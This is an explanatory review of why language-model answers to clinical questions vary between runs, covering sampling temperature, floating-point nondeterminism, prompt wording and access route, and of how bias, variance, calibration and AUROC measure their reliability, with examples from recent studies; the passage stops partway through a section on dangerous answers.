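# Clinical knowledge from language models: why answers vary and what combining several of them achieves

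## What a language model produces about a patient, and how its reliability is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a patient's record and a question, it can write a diagnosis, a risk assessment or a summary of the case. An analysis is one text of this kind, whether about a patient or about a disease or drug in general. A run is one execution of the model on a given input.

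A language model run twice on the same patient record can produce two different analyses. A doctor who reads only one cannot tell whether it is typical, so researchers have tried collecting several and reconciling them by voting, giving some more weight than others, comparing different models, or having models review each other's work. How much these methods can achieve depends on the kind of error, since some errors differ from run to run and others recur every time.

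### Knowledge about a code and knowledge about a patient

An electronic health record (EHR) stores much of a patient's history as codes, one for each diagnosis, procedure and drug. Suppose a 74-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes the blood thinner warfarin and is leaving hospital with a new prescription for the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. Given only the code for warfarin, a language model can write that the drug prevents clots, raises the risk of bleeding and interacts with many other medicines. This is code-level knowledge, which holds for anyone who takes the drug. Given her whole record, the model can produce patient-level knowledge, such as that the antibiotic will strengthen the effect of her warfarin, and that without a blood test in the next few days she may return to hospital with a bleed.

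The distinction comes from Yu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IntelliCare*, a method for predicting what will happen to hospital patients. They argue that patient-level analyses spare the user from sifting through general facts, most of which are irrelevant to the case. But such analyses also leave more room for disagreement. The same patient's condition, they note, may be described as "complex" in one analysis and "critical" in another.

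Code-level knowledge varies too. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had models score the severity of each disease three times. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.02 with GPT-4o-mini, 1.59 with GPT-5-nano and 1.16 with o3. This variation matters because one severity score can be used in the predictions for every patient with that disease.

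### How a model generates text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently across runs, describes the steps. The model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores from the extended text.

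The formula contains a setting, the temperature $T$. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal work this out for four tokens with the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the four are possible endings to "The patient's condition is":

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 87% | 64% | 45% |
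| complex | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| critical | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| hopeless | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. Most software then samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, about one run in seven would continue with "critical". Every later token in that run would depend on text containing that word, so a single draw can lead to a different account of the patient.

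At a temperature of exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the top token instead. That removes the random draw, but technical causes such as the way a provider's servers group requests can still change the output. A low temperature above zero leaves some randomness. With the scores above, a temperature of 0.2 gives "stable" a probability of about 99.6%, but if an analysis consisted of 200 choices with the same odds, the chance of getting the top token every time would be only about 47%. This probably helps explain why *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the text still varied substantially between runs at a temperature of 0.2. Users cannot always adjust the setting. According to the 2026 documentation of OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sends.

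### Variance and bias

Suppose the woman does come back with a bleed and stays in hospital for 6 days. On the day she arrives, two models each estimate the length of her stay in five runs. All the numbers are invented.

| | Five answers (days) | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 9, 6, 3, 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | +3 | 0 | 9 |

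Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and that average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 0 + 4 = 4 for Model A and 9 + 0 = 9 for Model B. Averaging the five answers eliminates Model A's error but doesn't change Model B's.

In older statistical work, variance describes how much a model's predictions change when it is retrained on different data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to one fixed model answering the same question many times, which is the sense that matters for combining analyses. For multiple-choice questions, they describe bias as a tendency to pick one specific wrong answer and variance as a tendency to pick inconsistently. They also compute the share of total error that comes from variance, which would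 be 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B. For the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, this share was higher on questions that took longer reasoning. They generally took at least 30 samples per question, so five runs give only a rough estimate of bias or variance.

The true value may depend partly on chance. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty in the illness itself, such as whether a cancer happens to spread. No model could have determined on the first day whether the stay would last 6 days or 7. Some spread between answers therefore accurately reflects the uncertainty in the case.

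### Why consistency does not show correctness

A doctor who saw only the ten estimates, without the outcome, would probably trust Model B. Real models can also be consistent but wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 "decision models", which choose among given options and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Each model answered 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, three times. One of them, Clef Flash, never changed its answer to a question between runs and was right on 73.7% of them, so it got the same 335 questions wrong each time. Solar Decide changed its answer on almost 8% of the questions but was right on about 83%.

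Rewording a question is a harsher test of consistency than repeating it, but a model can also pass this test with wrong answers. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Google's small model Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the models tested and the least accurate. It chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

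One source of such errors is outdated training text, because a model that has learned an old rule will tend to repeat it each time it is asked. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In July 2026, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 items. *AusClinBench* also traced the sources of wrong answers from ten models. Of the 153 it could classify, 66% gave an Australian rule that a newer one had replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value found in no rule.

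Consistency is still some evidence that a model is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which used non-clinical tasks, all four models were right more often on questions where they behaved consistently. This did not hold for hard questions, and hard cases are presumably where a doctor would most want a second opinion. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, 52 were scored as incorrect. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a form that the scoring missed, so roughly three in five of the 61 were actually wrong.

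### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. In October 2026, the best text-generating model in the comparison by Freyer and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.9% of MedQA questions correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong, and identifying them requires a confidence value for each answer. This value can come from the token probabilities, from a percentage the model writes when asked, or from agreement between repeated answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, used agreement between ten generations per question.

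Confidence is well calibrated if, among the answers given with a confidence of 70%, about 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Here are ten invented answers, grouped by confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

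The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14. Here, the entire error of 14 percentage points comes from overconfidence.

The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$ over individual answers, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the top row totals 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84. The three rows total 2.50, and dividing by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25. Lower is better for both measures. Some papers compute the Brier score over all the answer options instead. It then runs from 0 to 2, and a blind guess among four options scores 0.75, as *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) explains. Scores from different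 papers may therefore not be comparable.

Six of the ten answers were correct. Giving all ten a confidence of 0.6 would produce an expected calibration error of zero and a slightly better Brier score of 0.24, but it would not show which answers were wrong. A uniform confidence lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, which yield 15 wins, so the AUROC is 0.625. A confidence of 0.6 for every answer yields 0.5, the same as chance, and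 perfect separation yields 1.

The AUROC also measures how well a score separates patients who have a disease from those who do not. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, gave the records of 660 hospital patients to Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. They took the probability of the token for "yes" as the probability of the disease. The AUROC averaged 0.499, about chance level, and asking the models for a percentage raised it only to 0.509. A token probability describes how a text is likely to continue, which need not match how common a disease is among similar patients. Yet for sepsis the calibration error of the token probabilities was 0.07, lower than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same patients' data. The token probabilities stayed close to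 one third whoever the patient was, and 43% of the patients had sepsis, so the average gap between the probabilities and the actual rate was small. Both models are long superseded, but a low calibration error can still mislead in this way.

Freyer and colleagues looked at the answers to which each decision model gave a probability of at least 0.90. These probabilities averaged 0.982 for a model named JEV and 0.979 for Solar Decide, but 98.3% of JEV's answers were correct, compared with only 89.2% of Solar Decide's. A hospital that accepted all such answers without review would accept about 2 errors per hundred answers from JEV and 11 per hundred from Solar Decide.

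Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that the expected calibration error depends on how one draws the groups, a choice that researchers rarely justify. They consider the AUROC less useful in deployment because it reflects only the order of the confidence values. That seems too harsh for medicine, since doctors who have time to check only one answer in five need that order to choose which ones to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

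### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Calibrating a model usually means adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy. In the invented example, replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.7 with 0.5 would reduce the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but the AUROC would stay at 0.625. A fair test would use new answers, because this correction was fitted to the same ten answers it is judged on. A common technique, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a single number chosen to improve the match. It uses the formula given earlier, but changes the reported confidence and not how text is sampled.

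Yu and colleagues use "calibrate" differently. They take eight analyses of a patient and give more influence to those that fit the coded record and those that the model generated with less uncertainty. "Reweighting" is a clearer name for this. They judge the outcome by AUROC and other measures of predictive performance, none of which shows whether the predicted event happens to 30% of the patients given a 30% risk. The reweighted analyses could therefore rank patients by risk more accurately and still overstate every patient's risk.

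## Why the same clinical question gets different answers

Two answers to the same clinical question can differ because the software sampled different tokens or the servers rounded their sums differently. They can also differ because someone worded the question differently, used another product, or left part of the question unspecified. Researchers isolate each cause by holding the others fixed. The cause matters when combining answers, because rerunning the same prompt reveals only some of these differences.

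### Random sampling

The simplest test is to send one prompt many times, first with sampling off and then with it on. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a single computer that handled one request at a time. They sent each of three clinical prompts 20 times. With sampling off (temperature zero), every prompt gave 20 identical texts. With sampling on, the prompts about choosing a treatment and about the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient gave 14 to 20 different texts. The third prompt, which asked only for one laboratory value from a note, gave one text with one model and three with the other, presumably because such an answer has essentially one form.

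Differently worded answers can still recommend the same thing, so the main experiment compared actions. The two models worked as agents in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, taking a series of steps on their own to look up patient data and file orders. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B placed orders at both temperatures in 20 of the tasks. In ten of these, its orders differed between runs at 0.7 but not at 0.05, and the reverse never happened.

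At a temperature of 0.7, Llama placed an order in at least one of its five runs on 43 of the 50 tasks, and in none of those 43 did all five runs produce the same orders. In 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others didn't. In 28, the runs that placed orders differed in a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. When the task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77, one run stored "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, another stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third stored 77 under the diastolic code. In all 50 tasks, the runs had already diverged at the agent's first step.

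These were weak agents. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at a temperature of 0.7. When an agent passed every run of a task, its orders differed at most in the label attached to an identical code. So the experiment shows that failing agents fail in different ways, and a competent agent might be much steadier. MedAgentBench failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its score didn't reflect the variation between them.

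The effect of sampling is also very uneven across patients. In Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Instability Floors*, a model that identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 16 invented patients ten times each in August 2026. The study recorded six yes-or-no decisions per patient, such as whether to admit them. Two runs on the same patient disagreed on 8.7% of decisions, a rate the study calls the instability floor. If the model decides "yes" with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability

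$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 50% for an evenly balanced decision and under 10% when $p$ is 0.95. Of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs. The other 21 carried all the disagreement, and within them two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A low average can therefore coexist with near coin-flips for a few patients.

The researchers could not control Haiku's sampling settings, so they repeated the test at temperature zero on four small models they ran themselves. Disagreement fell to zero for Llama 3.1 8B (from 21.5%), Mistral 7B (from 9.5%) and Qwen3 4B (from 2.5%). For Phi-3 Mini it fell from 23.8% to 2.7%, and the researchers could not explain the remaining disagreement.

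### Variation at temperature zero

In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the same 16 patients through gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on Groq's commercial servers and got a different result. At temperature zero, the software was supposed to choose the most probable token every time, but pairs of runs still disagreed in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%), against about 10% at temperature 1. All 22 disagreements were about referral or admission.

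The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, no number exists between 1 and about 1.0078. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078.
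- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

Each token's score comes from very many such sums, so changing the order of addition shifts the scores slightly. This usually changes nothing, but it can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues examined two runs on the same question. In one, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software chose the top token both times, so each answer continued from a different word.

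Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions between identical requests to the timing of parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even when the calculations run in parallel. However, a server processes several users' requests together in batches of varying size, and the most efficient way to divide up a sum depends on the batch size. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

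To test this, Thinking Machines Lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This seems to settle the cause for a single server with fixed hardware.

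Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition test and about 1 point on a larger mathematics test. Two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the competition test, probably because a longer text has more places where two next words are almost equally likely. When the calculations used 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared for every model.

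Providers can remove the effect of batching if they accept slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that does this in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. In one test, 50 trials with Qwen3-8B produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode but only one in the deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducible research. A hospital that buys access to a hosted model should probably not assume the provider has turned this mode on.

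The clinical consequences are less clear than the mechanism. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their temperature-zero test while the server handled one to three other requests at the same time. They tested 12 set-ups, one for each combination of model and prompt, with and without a fixed seed (a number that determines the random draws). All 12 had produced identical text on every attempt when the server had no other requests, but with the added requests four produced two or three different texts in 20 attempts. The answer to the request for a single laboratory value never changed. For the deteriorating patient, the three texts gave the same action but differed in their wording and in the type of shock given as the cause. On Groq's servers the decisions themselves changed, though the cause is less certain. Groq reported 48 different system fingerprints,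 which identify the server configuration, over 400 calls, so hardware or software may have varied along with the batch.

### Wording and the patient's own voice

Rewording a question changes the input, so even a perfectly repeatable model may answer it differently. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models locally at temperature zero, which removed sampling as a source of variation. Each of 600 questions came in five versions: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, one that told the model to answer as a practising physician, and one with only the question and its options.

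Llama 3.2, the most accurate of the five models, gave the same answer to all five versions of only 35% of the 200 MedQA questions. Phi-3 Mini scored 48% on the bare questions and 26.5% when told to answer as a physician. Some of that drop may be due to format, because Hariprasad cut off every response after ten tokens, and about a tenth of Phi-3 Mini's MedQA responses contained no valid option.

Patients describe illness very differently from exam questions, and models can answer less accurately as a result. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), a Gemini model retold each of 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways: in clinical prose, in the voice of a patient under financial and work pressure, and in the voice of a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept all the original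 facts. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered without sampling. Their average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical prose, 54.6% for the patient under financial pressure and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphors. All 12 models did worse with both patients than with the clinical prose, and the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

In one case, a patient with a form of dementia denied having hallucinations in both the clinical version and the patient's version. The wording was "no hallucinations" in the first and "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in the second. Eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis, Pick's disease, from the clinical version. From the patient's version, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves seeing things that are not there.

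The voice may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often left the patient's age implicit and usually added details such as home remedies. The Gemini model also wrote the patient versions at a higher temperature. In 84 cases, the version with financial pressure happened to contain the whole original exam question word for word, but accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical prose. Missing facts cannot explain that gap, but the extra material could, by distracting the models. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these retellings.

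Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed just 14% of the accuracy gap. The gap halved when each model first rewrote the account as clinical prose and then answered from its own rewrite, so much of the lost accuracy seems to come from how the models read the original account.

The best-known clinical example of sensitivity to wording comes from a randomized trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios of an illness and asked what they would do. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now long superseded, between August and October 2024. Two of them sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment.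 One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According to the Australian news agency AAP, both answers came from GPT-4o.

Bean and colleagues cite the pair as an example of inconsistent responses to similar inputs. The pair is weak evidence that the wording caused the difference, because each message got only one answer. Sending either message twice might also have produced contradictory answers.

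A formula from *Instability Floors* shows how little one such pair can establish. Bellibatlu and colleagues derived it for changes in a patient's stated race, sex or insurance, but it applies equally to wording. Suppose the first message leads to emergency advice in 60% of runs and the second in 70%. One answer to each will then disagree with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$$

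Two answers to the first message disagree with probability 0.48 and two answers to the second with probability 0.42, an average of 0.45. Changing the wording adds only 0.01 to that average, the square of the 10-point difference. Detecting that effect in this one case would take many runs of each message. Across many cases, one run of each wording can be enough if the answers tend to shift in the same direction. Hariprasad and Singh and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by switching sampling off.

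### The route to the model

The same question can also reach the same model by different routes. A patient types it into ChatGPT, while a researcher usually sends it through the application programming interface (API), which lets software query the model directly. ChatGPT adds instructions, tools and safeguards that OpenAI does not fully publish.

*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University study, measured the difference. The researchers took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and sent each one three times by each route, with no chat history or medical records. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the routes were ChatGPT, the API and ChatGPT Health, a version for personal health questions. For GPT-5.4, they were ChatGPT and the API, both with web search. The researchers collected most answers in April 2026 and those from ChatGPT Health in August. ChatGPT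 Health did not activate for eight questions about someone else's health, so its results cover the other 42.

For each pair of answers, Pu and colleagues divided the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. If two answers each name six diagnoses or tests and have four in common, the overlap is 4/8, or 50%. Comparing answers from different routes with repeated answers from one route separates the effect of the route from ordinary variation between runs:

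| Items compared | Routes | Overlap within a route | Overlap between routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | ChatGPT and API | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | ChatGPT Health and API | 66.2% | 61.4% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | ChatGPT Health and ChatGPT | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT and API | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Cited web pages, GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT and API | 17–18% | 10.9% |
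| Cited websites, GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT and API | 39% | 29.8% |

Most of the variation in clinical concepts occurred even between runs on the same route. Switching between ChatGPT and the API lowered the overlap in concepts by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and ChatGPT Health was nearly indistinguishable from ordinary ChatGPT. The sources varied far more. Two answers to the same question on the same route shared fewer than one in five of the pages they cited, so a doctor who checks one answer's references has checked few of the references another patient will see.

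The form of the answers also differed between ChatGPT and the API, but not consistently across models. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and 98% of the ChatGPT answers invited the user to continue, compared with 71% from the API. With GPT-5.4, the difference in invitations reversed, with 67% in ChatGPT and 99% through the API. Tests through the API may therefore be a fair guide to which conditions ChatGPT mentions, but a poor guide to the form of its answers to patients.

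### Vague tasks and missing facts

Some questions permit several reasonable answers. One of the six decisions in *Instability Floors* was whether to advise caution with controlled drugs such as opioids, and the prompt gave no criteria for it. Claude Haiku 4.5's runs disagreed on this decision 17.9% of the time, compared with 2.2% for transfer to intensive care. It was the least stable decision for three of the six models in the study. The models may have read the vague instruction differently in each run, or the decision may be a contested one. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not separate these explanations, which would require a rerun with explicit criteria. Even clear criteria do not guarantee consistent answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B varied most on how urgent a case was, although a published triage handbook exists for that decision.

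Missing facts can also lead to different answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues sampled from the Oxford trial, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of runs when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Missing information probably explains much of that drop, though the conversations also differed from the full scenarios in wording and length.

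Missing information doesn't always make the answers vary. If a patient doesn't say how suddenly a headache began, the model may assume a sudden onset in some runs and a gradual one in others, and its advice will differ. But if it tends to assume a gradual onset, which is more common, nearly every answer will be reassuring. Asking the patient would help in both cases, but only in the first would disagreement between the answers show that a question was needed.

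### What repeating one prompt can expose

Answers to a repeated prompt can vary because of sampling and, on a shared server, because of rounding too. Repeated runs don't separate the two effects and can miss both. If the seed is fixed, five runs may repeat the same random draw, and runs on a private machine with little traffic don't show how rounding varies when a server is also processing other people's requests.

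Repeating a question with the same wording and route doesn't reveal the effects of either, because neither changes between runs. Detecting those effects requires several wordings or several routes, with repeated runs of each. Repeated runs reveal vagueness and missing facts only when they fill the gap differently. For example, if the record of the woman on warfarin left out her new antibiotic, ten analyses could all conclude that her next blood test can wait until her routine appointment.

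## How much clinical answers vary between runs

Researchers usually measure variation by sending one prompt several times and counting how often the answer changes. Some models never changed an answer, while others reversed a treatment decision in two runs out of five. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as a change.

### Recommendations that reverse

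A 72-year-old woman takes the blood thinner apixaban because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She comes into hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and a doctor seals the vessel. On her second day she feels better and wants to go home. Should she restart apixaban before she leaves?

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put this case and three others to six models in March and April 2025. They chose decisions on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors differ. The other cases were about giving a blood transfusion, discharging a patient whose kidney test had slightly worsened, and "bridging", which means giving a short-acting blood thinner while a patient pauses apixaban for a procedure. Each model answered each case in five fresh sessions. The table gives its most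 frequent recommendation and the number of runs, out of five, that agreed with it:

| Model | Transfuse? | Restart apixaban? | Discharge? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No, 4 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |
| o1 | Yes, 5 | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 4 | No, 5 |
| Grok 3 | Yes, 3 | No, 3 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 | No, 5 | No, 3 |
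| OpenEvidence | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |

Landon and colleagues report these counts as internal consistency, the share of runs that gave the most frequent answer. The lowest value was 0.60, the minimum possible for a yes-or-no question asked five times. Of the 24 combinations of model and case, six split three to two, six split four to one, and twelve had the same answer in all five runs. Averaged over all 24, two runs of the same model on the same case gave different answers 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues was 8.7%, on a set of decisions that included many clear-cut ones.

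A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 will give five identical answers about a third of the time, so some of the unanimous results probably hide variation. The cases were only a few sentences long, and Landon and colleagues think a fuller record might have produced more consistent answers.

Newer models were more consistent on yes-or-no questions of medical ethics. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave each model 60 short dilemmas three times at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one dilemma and answered each of the other 59 the same way in all three runs. GPT-5 was consistent on 95% of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%. Llama-3-8B, a small and much older model, never changed an answer. The temperature setting may explain part of the difference from the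 hospital cases, where Landon and colleagues left each product at its default.

### Differences in wording and differences in care

Most clinical text can't be reduced to yes or no, and comparing longer answers requires a measure of how different they are. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration and applies them to language models. Repeatability is agreement between results obtained under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the researchers specify in advance. The framework measures repeatability by comparing a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. It measures reproducibility by comparing answers across five prompts that ask for different styles of reasoning, such as working from the mechanism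 of a disease or updating probabilities with each finding.

Shyr and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, all now superseded. They used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, without the answer options, and 90 real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose doctors could not identify their illness. Each model answered every question and case 100 times with each of five prompts, which produced 912,000 answers in total.

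To compare so many texts, they used software that converts a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists runs from −1 to 1. The semantic repeatability score is the average similarity $\bar{c}$ over all pairs of runs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{\bar{c} + 1}{2}$$

An average similarity of 0.8 therefore becomes a score of 0.9, and texts with a similarity of 0 still score 0.5. A separate "internal" score measures how concentrated the token probabilities were, rather than how much the finished answers differed. It is 1 if the model always put all the probability on one token and 0 if it spread the probability evenly over the 30 candidates that the settings allowed.

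The scores depended on the combination of model, prompt and type of case. ChatGPT-4's answers were most alike when the prompt told it to update probabilities. For all three models, changing the prompt affected the scores less on the undiagnosed patients than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a complex case may narrow what a model can plausibly write. They also suggest that the models had no memorized pattern for these unpublished cases and fell back on generic reasoning, in which case the similarity would not be a reason to trust the answers.

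A more basic weakness of similarity scores is that they can miss clinically important differences. "Restart apixaban before discharge" and "do not restart apixaban before discharge" share a subject and nearly all their words, so software will often rate them as similar. Two differently worded versions of the same plan may score lower. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) had a Gemini model write 20 exercise plans for each of six people. The average similarity between plans for the same person ranged from 0.879 to 0.939, but a score of 0.88 could reflect either a few synonyms or a different exercise intensity. A follow-up with three models, *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a model will also look very consistent if it fails to adapt its plans to the patient and writes much the same one every time.

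Counting decisions avoids the problem of wording but can miss differences that matter. In the study by Landon and colleagues, the models that advised against restarting apixaban recommended waiting from 4 to 14 days. Landon and colleagues counted all of these answers as "no", though ten extra days without a blood thinner could matter a great deal to a patient at risk of a stroke. They also gave "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" the same weight.

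*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that tested models on the work of tumor boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. Only nine repeated identical queries, and only four systematically distinguished minor disagreements from clinically significant ones. One study of 362 breast cancer patients found that 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while another found 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in head and neck cancer. The difference could come from the models, the cancers or the definition of "consistent". Some early models were consistent when the choice was narrow. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same heart treatment for the same patient in all ten runs, while smaller models such as BioGPT gave contradictory answers.

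### Dangerous answers that come and go

Doctors can instead grade each answer by its likely consequences for the patient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, using 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. Between August and December 2025, they gave each case to each of six models three times, at least a day apart. Two emergency physicians scored each answer's diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5, for a total of 3 to 15, without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as dangerous if it scored 2 or less on any of the three parts.

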